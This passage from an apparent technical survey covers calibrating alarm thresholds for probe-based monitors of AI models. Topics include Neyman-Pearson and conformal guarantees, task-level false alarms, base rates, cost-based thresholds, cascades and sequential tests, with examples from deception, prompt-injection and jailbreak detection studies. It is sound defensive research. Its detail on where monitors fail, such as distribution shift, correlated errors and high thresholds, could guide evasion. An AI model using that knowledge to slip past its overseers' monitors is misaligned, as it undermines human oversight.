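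The lemma assumes that the operator knows both densities, which is unrealistic for deception. The densities are also hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, as activations do. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) therefore takes any classifier's score and chooses only the threshold. This method does not guarantee the best possible detection rate, but it can guarantee the false-positive rate without requiring the operator to know the shape of either distribution.

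### A guarantee from a finite sample

If an alarm threshold is set so that 5% of held-out benign cases score above it, the true false-positive rate can still exceed 5%. Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 benign cases, and the true rate was below 5% in only about half of them. Splitting the benign data into five parts and averaging their error rates did no better.

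The 95th percentile of a sample of benign scores is about as likely to fall below the population's 95th percentile as above it. With 500 benign cases, the resulting false-alarm rate is typically off by only about one percentage point, which many operators could tolerate. With 100 cases, it is typically off by more than two points. If the target rate is 0.1%, the sample might contain no cases from the top 0.1% of the benign distribution.

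Tong and colleagues therefore add a margin for bad luck. Gao uses an equivalent method for probes:

1. Collect m benign units that played no part in training the probe, independently of one another and from the same population that the monitor will meet in use.
2. Score the units and sort them from highest to lowest. Call the r-th highest score T_r.
3. For each r, calculate an upper bound on the true false-positive rate of a threshold at T_r.
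4. Pick the largest r whose bound is within the budget, and raise an alarm only when a new score is strictly above T_r. If no r qualifies, set no threshold.

The bound in step 3 works for scores with any distribution. Each calibration unit has a value u, the share of the benign population that scores higher than it does. A randomly chosen unit has a 5% chance of being in the top 5%, and the same holds for any other percentage, so u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate of a threshold at T_r is the u of the r-th highest unit, which is the r-th smallest of m uniform random numbers. This rate therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1, and its mean is r/(m + 1). The bound is the value that the rate exceeds with probability δ, which is the 95th percentile when δ = 0.05.

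There is another way to calculate the risk. The threshold breaks the budget α only if fewer than r of the m calibration units came from the top α of the benign population. The probability of that is

Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. With 100 units and a 5% budget, the risk is 0.6% for the highest score, 3.7% for the second-highest and 11.8% for the third-highest. An operator who wants 95% confidence must therefore use the second-highest score.

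Requiring this confidence lowers the detection rate. With a threshold at the second-highest of 100 scores, the actual false-positive rate averages 2%, less than half the 5% the operator was willing to accept. In the running example, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 2% cuts the detection rate from 26% to 15%. More benign data recovers most of the loss. With 10,000 benign units and a 1% budget, the operator could set the threshold at roughly the 84th-highest score, where the actual false-positive rate averages 0.84%.

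The highest score of all is the most cautious threshold the sample can provide. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if even that score cannot meet the requirement, no other rank can. For r = 1, the formula reduces to (1 − α)^m, the probability that the whole sample missed the top α of the population. Setting this to at most δ and taking logarithms gives the minimum sample size:

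m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| False-positive budget | Minimum benign units at 95% confidence | Average true rate at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% |

At 95% confidence, the minimum number of held-out benign units is roughly 3 divided by the false-alarm budget. (Tong and colleagues give 45 units for a 10% budget at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% budget at 90% confidence, but their formula gives 29 and 45 respectively.) Training data doesn't count towards this minimum, so adding more may improve the probe's detection rate but doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

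Tied scores can invalidate the result. Ties can occur, for example, when a monitor rounds scores to whole numbers. If ten units share the threshold score and the monitor raises an alarm at or above it, the false-positive rate could be far above the allowed rate. Raising an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold prevents this, but causes some missed detections. Gao's original code also raised alarms for scores equal to the threshold, and correcting this happened not to change any decision.

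The 95% guarantee also applies only to a single calibration. An operator who recalibrated every week with fresh data could expect up to two or three of the year's 52 thresholds to have false-alarm rates above the budget. If an operator tried 20 probes on the same benign sample and kept the probe with the most convenient threshold, the guarantee would not cover that threshold unless the calculation accounted for the selection.

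### What counts as one false alarm

The method requires independent units, so it can't treat every token or agent step as a separate unit. Steps in the same task share most of their text, so 1,000 steps from ten tasks provide much less information than 1,000 steps that each come from a different task.

If each of n benign steps has a false-positive rate of p and the errors are independent, the rate per task is

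1 − (1 − p)^n

If a probe has a false-alarm rate of p = 5% at each of n = 10 steps and its errors are independent, 40% of tasks will have at least one false alarm. Without independence, this task-level rate can be anywhere from p to n × p (capped at 100%), which here means 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the errors always coincide, so that one task in 20 has a false alarm at all ten steps and the others have none. It is 50% if no task has more than one false alarm. Gao concludes that step-level error rates cannot determine the task-level rate, however much step-level data an operator collects.

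One solution is to divide the false-alarm rate allowed per task by the number of steps. For a ten-step task with a 5% limit, a rate of 0.5% per step keeps the task's rate at or below 5%, however the errors at different steps depend on each other. But if the errors tend to coincide, the true rate per task could be as low as 0.5%, and the operator would lose detections for no benefit.

A better solution is to calibrate on whole tasks, using the highest score at any step of each benign task as that task's only score. An alarm occurs during a task exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the procedure for independent units applies unchanged. The steps within a task can depend on one another in any way, as long as the tasks are independent. The 59 units for a 5% budget are then 59 tasks.

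In the running example with ten-step tasks, a 5% false-alarm rate per task requires a threshold of 2.57 instead of 1.64. If all ten steps are bad, the monitor raises an alarm in 45% of tasks. If only one step is bad, it raises an alarm in 10% of tasks, and about half of those alarms would have occurred anyway. Longer tasks require a higher threshold, which makes a single bad step harder to detect.

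The operator also has to decide what counts as one task. If a system retries failed tasks, the unit could be a single attempt or the whole set of attempts. The mathematics doesn't determine which to use, and a threshold calibrated for one is not guaranteed to keep the same false-alarm rate for the other.

### Conformal thresholds

Robotics researchers often threshold episode maxima slightly differently, using conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case against earlier ones. They monitor a robot for signs of failure and calibrate on rollouts (complete attempts at a task) in which the robot succeeded. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets each task's threshold at the 90th percentile of the maximum scores in that task's calibration rollouts.

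The exact rule for n benign episodes is to sort their maxima from lowest to highest and put the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If a new benign episode comes from the same population, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among the old and new maxima, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most α. With 100 episodes and a false-alarm budget of α = 5%, the threshold is the 96th-lowest maximum, or the fifth-highest.

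For a 5% false-positive budget and 100 maxima, the conformal method sets the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum, while the Beta method uses the second-highest. The conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Its threshold has an average true false-positive rate of 4.95%, but the true rate is above 5% for 44% of calibration sets and above 8.9% for one in 20. The Beta method ensures that the true rate exceeds the budget for at most 5% of calibration sets.

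The conformal method also needs fewer episodes: 19 for a 5% false-alarm limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. It is reasonable for an operator who runs many monitors or recalibrates often, since high and low false-alarm rates will roughly cancel out. For one threshold that will stay in place for months, the Beta method seems the better choice, because the conformal guarantee is only an average over possible calibration sets and the operator has drawn just one.

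Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on language models. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score crosses a fixed threshold. For the average guarantee, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(false alarms in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

which amounts to pretending that the next benign episode will raise a false alarm. For the high-confidence guarantee, they use an upper bound on the false-positive rate that is somewhat looser than the Beta bound.

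In one test, two models solved maths problems step by step while a separate 7-billion-parameter model estimated whether each step was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both thresholds met their guarantees. As expected, the average threshold, which is less cautious, caught more of the wrong solutions. On average, both raised the alarm about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught.

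Monitors with the same guaranteed limit on false alarms can have very different detection rates. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate model with a signal that needs almost no extra compute, the lowest probability Mistral had assigned to any of its own tokens in a step, detection at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to around 50%. They also reversed the procedure, using unsafe examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on missed detections. This left the false-alarm rate uncontrolled, and it was high when the limit on misses was strict. The reversed procedure requires trustworthy examples of the bad state, so it suits detecting wrong answers to maths problems much better than detecting deception.

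If benign scores tend to peak at one stage, such as when a robot grasps an object, a single threshold for the whole episode has to clear that peak and will be unnecessarily high at every other stage. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the constant threshold simple but conservative, and also considers thresholds that follow the average benign score over time.

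Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested the choice of guarantee on a real probe that reads the activations of a robot-arm control model to predict failures. They trained and calibrated the probe 14 times, using 66 to 90 successful episodes for each calibration, and tried seven false-alarm targets between 10% and 50%. On new episodes of familiar tasks, the conformal threshold met its target in 57% to 71% of the runs.

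Podolinsky and colleagues argue that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But an average guarantee implies a success rate only a little above half, and the average held up well, with a mean false-alarm rate of 19.2% against a 20% target. The false sense of safety comes from misreading the 20% as a limit for each robot.

The paper's own method is designed to give 90% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one target and the early-detection rate is above another. On familiar tasks, both targets were met in every run it certified. It did not certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs at false-alarm targets of 15% or more, and it certified none at a 10% target. The certified thresholds were also more conservative. At the 20% target, they caught 58% of failures in time, compared with 73% for the conformal thresholds, although the 58% covers only the seven certified runs.

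### Four tests of probes as alarms

Gao applied the high-confidence method to four prediction problems, using budgets of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence:

- whether a user's message describes a high-stakes situation, using the Models Under Pressure dataset
- whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything, using the LASR dataset
- whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, using the AgentDojo benchmark
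- whether a web agent will fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a customer-management program, using ST-WebAgentBench.

For each problem, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible text, one that used only activations, and one that used both. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests were prospective, meaning Gao fixed the models, thresholds and success criteria before generating the test data. The other two tests were retrospective because earlier results on those datasets were known.

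| Monitor | Benign calibration units | AUROC | Detected at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detected at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, joint | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, joint | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, average activation | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
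| Web agent, activation | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

No monitor met Gao's requirement of detecting at least 80% of bad cases at both budgets. That requirement is a project rule with no special significance, and a monitor that catches 64% of high-stakes messages while flagging 0.7% of the others could still be very useful. Adding activations to the text monitor also helped on the first two problems, raising detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages and by 11 for refusals.

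The refusal test had a data leak, since 207 of its 969 requests also appeared in the official training set. On the other 762, the joint monitor's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.943, and it detected 70.7% of refusals at the 5% budget. Gao's conclusions therefore don't depend on the repeated requests.

AgentDojo produced the largest gap between AUROC and detection. Gao ran each test case ten times, because the agent's choices are partly random, and read the activations just after the agent received the hidden instruction. A case counted as a false alarm if at least one of its safe attempts scored above the threshold, and as a detection if at least one of its unsafe attempts did. Of the 82 cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

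The probe that caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget averaged activations over the whole request. It caught only four at the 10% budget, although it had the best AUROC of any AgentDojo monitor on single attempts. Each calibration case's maximum was the highest of up to ten safe scores, and the threshold had to exceed nearly all of these maxima. A few safe attempts with very high scores could therefore push the threshold too high to catch unsafe cases, much as the spy novels did for probe B.

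With only 38 cases, the true detection rate at the 5% budget could be as high as 9%. Gao had also required at least 40 unsafe cases and labels the test as insufficiently supported. This probe was part of a secondary analysis. The probe in the main analysis used the activation at the last token of the request and caught two of the 38 cases at the same budget.

The results also depended heavily on the number of attempts. Gao recalibrated the joint monitor for each of the ten attempts separately, as if the system never retried. At the 10% budget, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 96% across the attempts. There were few cases, so much of that range is probably chance. Still, the ten-attempt result can't be assumed to hold for an agent that gets one try, or for a system that stops at the first alarm.

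### Why a threshold fails

Gao separates three reasons for the failures, because each requires a different response.

The web-agent test had too few benign task templates for calibration. It had 23, but at 95% confidence a 10% false-alarm budget needs 29 and a 5% budget needs 59. Gao's method therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-positive rate was zero, but Gao rightly refuses to count that as a success. The shortage was easy to overlook because the test set contained 2,237 scored steps, while calibration counted templates. With 23 templates, the method could have set a threshold for the 10% budget at 91% confidence, or for a 12.2% budget at 95% confidence. Six more would have been enough for the 10% budget at 95% confidence, though the resulting threshold would not necessarily have given a useful detection rate.

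For refusals, data was plentiful, but the probe's highest benign scores overlapped with too many of the bad ones. Gao checked this by setting the activation monitor's threshold at a plain percentile, without the safety margin. At the 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.3%, while false alarms rose to 11.4%, slightly over the limit. The margin therefore caused part of the shortfall, and more calibration data would reduce the margin. At the 5% budget, the plain percentile gave only 74.8% detection, and no amount of benign data could have brought that monitor to 80%.

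Training a probe for the low-false-alarm region might help. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a version that considered only false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. For a variant trained for a 5% limit, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. The improvement at 10% is weak evidence for the method because Gao had already seen the test results, but it shows that the probe with the highest AUROC can be the worse alarm.

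The AgentDojo monitors exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget because the test data differed from the calibration data. The last-token probe's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration maxima, with an upper bound of 8.9% on its false-positive rate. The probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and the joint and text-only monitors each did so in 15 (20%). If calibration and test cases had been independent draws from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.17%.

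Gao attributes this to a mismatch between the two sets, which contained different user tasks. Dependence between cases may also have contributed. AgentDojo builds its cases by pairing users' tasks with malicious instructions, so many cases share a user task, and 100 of them may provide far less information than 100 independent cases. Either problem would invalidate the certificate. An operator could distinguish the two problems by calibrating on one case per user task, but that would leave a much smaller sample.

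Even a valid certificate limits only the average false-alarm rate across the population. At the 5% budget, the text-only monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on cases set in Slack, a workplace messaging application. Users of one application can therefore receive most of the false alarms while the overall rate stays within the budget. Guaranteeing a rate for each application would require a separate calibration set of at least 59 units for each.

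Podolinsky and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with their robot probe. At the 20% target, the conformal threshold's average false-alarm rate was 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on unfamiliar ones. More data from the familiar tasks would not have prevented this. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) notes, about its own conformal monitor for robots, that limiting false alarms on successful runs in unfamiliar situations is impossible without assumptions about those situations or data from failures.

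## Rare events: base rates, false alarms and second checks

Even when a threshold meets its guaranteed false-positive rate, nearly all of its alarms can be false if bad episodes are rare. With a 1% false-positive rate, for example, the false alarms can far outnumber all the bad episodes.

### The share of alarms that are true

Let π be the base rate (the share of episodes that are bad), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Out of all episodes, a share π × d are bad and raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π) × f are benign and raise one anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

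share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is bad, and a probe catches 95% of bad episodes at a 1% false-positive rate. A million episodes would divide like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106.

The probe is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability that an episode is bad from one in 10,000 to one in 106. An alarm multiplies the odds that an episode is bad by the likelihood ratio, d/f = 95. But the odds started at 9,999 to 1 against, so after an alarm they are still about 105 to 1 against.

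Catching every bad episode would hardly help, since only one alarm in 101 would then be real. Halving the false-positive rate instead would make one alarm in 54 real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To certify that rate with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 31,500 held-out benign episodes.

### The same problem in computer security

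Intrusion detection systems scan a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit the usefulness of these systems more than missed attacks do. Axelsson's example is a hypothetical site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

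If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions and its false-positive rate were one in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also covers how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he used studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. If reviewers stop reading a probe's alarms, they will miss the real ones too, however high the probe's measured detection rate.

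Axelsson's base rate and the one used here, one in 10,000, are both assumptions. An operator who doesn't know how often a deployed model deceives its users can't calculate what share of alarms are true, but can try several plausible base rates and see which conclusions hold for all of them.

### A threshold based on costs

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal wastes resources when most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. An operator who can quantify the harm from each kind of error can calculate which signals to act on.

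Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alarm would have prevented. For a case with score x, raising an alarm is cheaper on average than staying silent when

P(bad | x) × C_M > P(benign | x) × C_FA

By Bayes' rule, P(bad | x) / P(benign | x) equals the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). The operator should therefore raise an alarm when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > (C_FA × (1 − π)) / (C_M × π)

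where f₁ and f₀ are again the densities of the score in the bad and benign states. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with a different way of choosing k: the costs and the base rate determine it, instead of a false-alarm budget. The rule is equivalent to raising an alarm whenever the probability that the case is bad exceeds C_FA / (C_FA + C_M). That version looks simpler, but it needs scores that are calibrated as probabilities at the base rate in use.

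The best threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. In the running example, the likelihood ratio of a score x is e^(x − 1/2), so a threshold of k on the likelihood ratio is a threshold of 1/2 + ln k on the score. The table gives thresholds for cases judged on a single score, using invented costs.

| Response to an alarm | Cost if benign | Harm prevented if bad | Threshold if 1 in 10,000 is bad | Threshold if 1 in 1,000 is bad |
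|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | $0.01 | $100 | 0.50 | −1.80 |
| Human review | $5 | $8,000 | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| Block | $50 | $10,000 | 4.41 | 2.11 |

When bad cases become ten times as common, every threshold falls by ln 10, or 2.3. At the lower base rate, the system should log 31% of benign cases and 69% of bad ones, and send 1% of benign cases and 9% of bad ones to a reviewer. A single score from such a weak probe is almost never enough evidence to justify blocking, since only 0.03% of bad cases score above the blocking threshold of 4.41.

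The reviews are worth their cost even though only about one in 1,080 finds a bad case. In a million cases, false alarms would cost about $49,000 and the reviews would prevent about $73,000 of harm. So a low share of true alarms is not enough reason to switch a monitor off. But the calculation assumes that reviewers read the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, which Axelsson doubted.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through a commercial example in which a language model drafts replies to customers. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, having a senior agent review a correct draft costs $0.42, and 2% of drafts contain errors. The rule gives a likelihood-ratio threshold of only 0.41, so a review is worthwhile even when the evidence slightly favours the draft being correct. Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries. Reviewing every draft would already save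 nearly 60% of that. The best monitor, a single sparse-autoencoder feature with a high threshold, saves 99.1%. That leaves a cost of only $9, so the monitor must miss fewer than one error in 100. Because it is so accurate, this example is a poor guide to how monitors would perform on harder problems such as deception.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold for their Gemini misuse probes to minimise a weighted average of error rates. They gave missed attacks a weight of 5, false alarms on ordinary prompts 50, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. For attacks and ordinary prompts, these weights imply a likelihood-ratio threshold of 50/5 = 10. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, that threshold would be right for an operator who considered a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

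An earlier version of their metric gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which under the same assumption makes a miss only 200 times as bad as a false alarm. They changed the weights because the probes were missing too many attacks. With the new weights, the probe design they selected missed 8.6% of short attack prompts instead of 16.7%, but its false alarms on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. Both settings are defensible, and no measurement of the probe could have settled which to use.

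### Adding a second check

A language model that reads the whole conversation can be more accurate than a probe, but it takes far more compute. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) timed both on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. A probe took 0.23 milliseconds per request, and a separate safety check by the model took 96 milliseconds. A two-stage system, or cascade, runs the probe on every request and passes only suspicious or uncertain cases to the language model.

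Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, 95% detection and 1% false positives, and the system raises a final alarm only if both checks flag an episode. If their errors are independent given the hidden state, the likelihood ratios multiply to 95 × 95 = 9,025, which almost offsets the initial odds of 9,999 to 1 against an episode being bad. Out of a million episodes, the probe flags 95 bad ones and 9,999 benign ones. The second check then flags about 90 of those bad episodes and about 100 of the benign ones. About 47% of the final alarms are real, compared with 0.9% for the probe alone, but the system misses about ten bad episodes instead of five.

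An operator could instead raise an alarm when either check flags an episode. That would catch 99.75% of bad episodes, but only one alarm in 200 would be real. In the customer-service example, combining the feature with a noisy rule-based check this way cost more than using the feature alone.

### Why shared errors matter

If the probe and the second check are independent given the hidden state, benign episodes that set off the probe are no more likely than other benign episodes to set off the second check. This is a strong assumption, because a chapter of a spy novel or an exercise from a security course might well set off both.

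If the second check repeated 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain, and the share of remaining alarms that were real would drop from 47% to 8%. If it repeated half of them, the share would be under 2%. The 10% figure corresponds to a correlation of only 0.09 between the two checks' false alarms. A test on 1,000 benign episodes could easily miss this correlation, because the probe would raise only about ten false alarms and the second check would repeat about one. Operators therefore need to measure the second check's false-positive rate on benign cases that the probe has already flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

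Shared errors matter less on bad episodes. If the second check mostly misses episodes that the probe has already missed, it discards few real alarms.

*Agentic Security* (2026) makes the same calculation for AI systems that search software for vulnerabilities. If 5% of candidate findings are real, a second stage raises the share of true reports from 14% to 57%, provided the two stages' errors are independent. The paper says the gain disappears if both stages use the same model family with different prompts, because they tend to fail on the same inputs, and the second stage then only adds latency. It recommends that the second stage use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model can't fake.

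A misleading passage can affect both a probe and a language-model reviewer. They use different evidence, but the activations the probe reads come from the same text the reviewer reads. Only measurements can show how much their errors overlap.

### McKenzie and colleagues' cascade

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training examples were synthetic, and the six test datasets included medical transcripts, posts about mental health and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used about a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected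 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model detected 55%.

The test sets contained equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so about 98% of the probe's alarms at that threshold would be true. With the same probe and threshold, that share would fall to 30% if one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, and to 0.4% if one in 10,000 were.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes are better suited to initial filtering than to working alone. When an alarm leads only to further analysis, they consider false-positive rates of 20% to 40% potentially reasonable. Accepting that many false alarms makes the detection rate much higher, which matters because a second stage can't recover a case the probe misses. But the second stage would then have to review 20% to 40% of benign traffic, so filtering would reduce the amount it reviews by a factor of only 2.5 to 5.

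The cascade ranked the cases by probe score, sent a fixed percentage nearest the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those cases. It typically matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model performed as well when it read only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it read all of them. Even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the combined result, so the two must have made somewhat different errors. However, the cascade did not beat the strongest language model, and adding a prompted 1-billion-parameter model made the results much worse than the probe's alone.

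Routing cases near the median makes sense only because half the test cases were high-stakes. When nearly all traffic is benign, the median score is a typical benign score. In the running example, if bad cases are rare, the 10% of cases nearest the median include only 6% of the bad ones, while the highest-scoring 10% include 39%. McKenzie and colleagues say they would not recommend median routing in deployment. Their experiment is good evidence that the two monitors complement each other, but it doesn't show how much a cascade would save on real traffic.

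### Two thresholds in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its probe score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one, and sends prompts with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check. The lower and upper thresholds correspond to the review and blocking thresholds in the cost table. Prompts above the upper threshold get no second check, so the probe's evidence there has to be strong enough by itself to outweigh the low base rate of attacks.

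The search for the best pair of thresholds starts from a system that sends every prompt to the language model. It then moves prompts from the two ends of the probe's score range to the probe, beginning with those that add the least error per language model call saved. Some of these changes reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either the probe or the language model alone.

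Kramár and colleagues measured a weighted test error of 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferring about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash brought the error below both. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its inference cost. Deferring 8% of prompts would still save a lot, but if those prompts were of average length, Flash would cost about one twelfth as much as it would reading them all, not one fiftieth. An appendix puts the deferred share at about 3%, which is closer to the reported saving, and the cost estimate may also refer to a different point on the curve.

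The improvement in accuracy is less certain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking of the methods. They also tried a range of thresholds and plotted the results on the test data, which could make the best cascade look slightly better than it is. At every level of cost, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave better results as the reviewer than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

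### Cascades on live traffic

When bad cases are rare, the second stage's workload depends almost entirely on how many benign cases reach it. *StepShield* (2026) tested this with a monitor for AI agents that used fixed text patterns as its first stage and sent uncertain steps to a language model. It sent on between 25% and 27% of steps as the rate of rogue behaviour varied from 1% to 20%. An operator can therefore estimate how many reviews will be needed without knowing the base rate, although the share of alarms that are true still depends on it.

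Anthropic developed a cascade to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built one from two language models. The smaller model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the larger one. Since a flag from the smaller model led to a second check instead of a refusal, they could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their collected attacks. But because it had to read every exchange, the smaller model accounted for about 77% of the total computation.

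They then replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which cut the system's compute to an eighth. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges. The second stage combines the probe's score (weighted at 55%) with a separate classifier's (45%). Because the second stage reuses the probe's score, its errors can't be independent of the first stage's. Still, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier together can be more robust than either alone.

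The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe escalates. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is accurate only if hardly any of the flagged exchanges were attacks. The flag rate also limits the share of flagged exchanges that can be attacks. If one exchange in 10,000 were an attack, at most one in five flagged exchanges could be an attack, even if the system caught every one. If one in 100,000 were an attack, the limit would be one in 50.

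## Adding up evidence over tokens and steps

A monitor can get more evidence by sending suspicious cases to a language model, but taking more probe readings requires less compute. The probe can score every token and step of an episode with almost no overhead. In the running example, one reading catches 9% of bad steps at a 1% false-positive rate, while 16 readings together can catch 95% of bad episodes. The 95% figure assumes that errors are independent across readings, which is rarely true within the same episode.

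### Why log likelihood ratios add

When readings are independent given the hidden state, their log likelihood ratios add up to the log likelihood ratio of the whole series. The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to a series as well as to a single score, so the best rule for any false-positive rate is a threshold on this sum.

In the running example, the log likelihood ratio of a score x is x − 1/2, so after n steps the total is

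S = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − n/2

The total averages −n/2 in the benign state and +n/2 in the bad state, with a standard deviation of √n in both, so the gap between the averages grows faster than the spread. After 16 steps, the averages are −8 and 8 and the standard deviation is 4. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is −8 + 2.33 × 4 = 1.3, which corresponds to an average score of 0.58. The total exceeds this threshold in 95% of bad episodes.

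| Steps | Gap in standard deviations | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 37% |
| 9 | 3 | 75% |
| 16 | 4 | 95% |
| 25 | 5 | 99.6% |

Cruder ways of combining the scores lose some of this. A monitor that only counted the steps scoring above 0.5, and raised an alarm at ten or more out of 16, would have a false-positive rate of 0.9%. But it would catch only 80% of bad episodes, because a count gives a score of 0.6 the same weight as a score of 3.

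Evidence accumulates at a rate equal to the KL divergence (*Bayes, E-values and Testing*, 2026), so a probe with half the divergence needs roughly twice as many steps to gather the same amount of evidence.

### Wald's sequential test

A test with a fixed length of 16 steps wastes time on easy cases. Some bad episodes produce overwhelming evidence after five steps, and some benign ones look harmless almost at once. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the likelihood ratio after every step and stops as soon as the ratio leaves a band. If α is the permitted false-positive rate and β the permitted rate of misses, the test

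- raises an alarm when the ratio reaches A = (1 − β)/α
- declares the episode benign when the ratio falls to B = β/(1 − α)
- otherwise takes another reading.

With a 1% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, A is 95 and B is about 0.05, so the boundaries on the log scale are 4.55 and −2.99.

The upper boundary limits false positives because any series of scores that ends there is at least 95 times as probable in the bad state as in the benign one. Summing these probabilities over all such series shows that the detection rate is at least 95 times the false-positive rate. Since the detection rate can't exceed 100%, the false-positive rate can't be much above 1%. The same argument with the states swapped gives the lower boundary.

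Suppose the first six scores are 1.9, 0.2, 1.4, 2.1, 0.8 and 1.6. Subtracting 1/2 from each and adding up the results gives running totals of 1.4, 1.1, 2.0, 3.6, 3.9 and 5.0, so the test raises an alarm at the sixth step. None of the six scores crosses the single-step threshold of 2.33.

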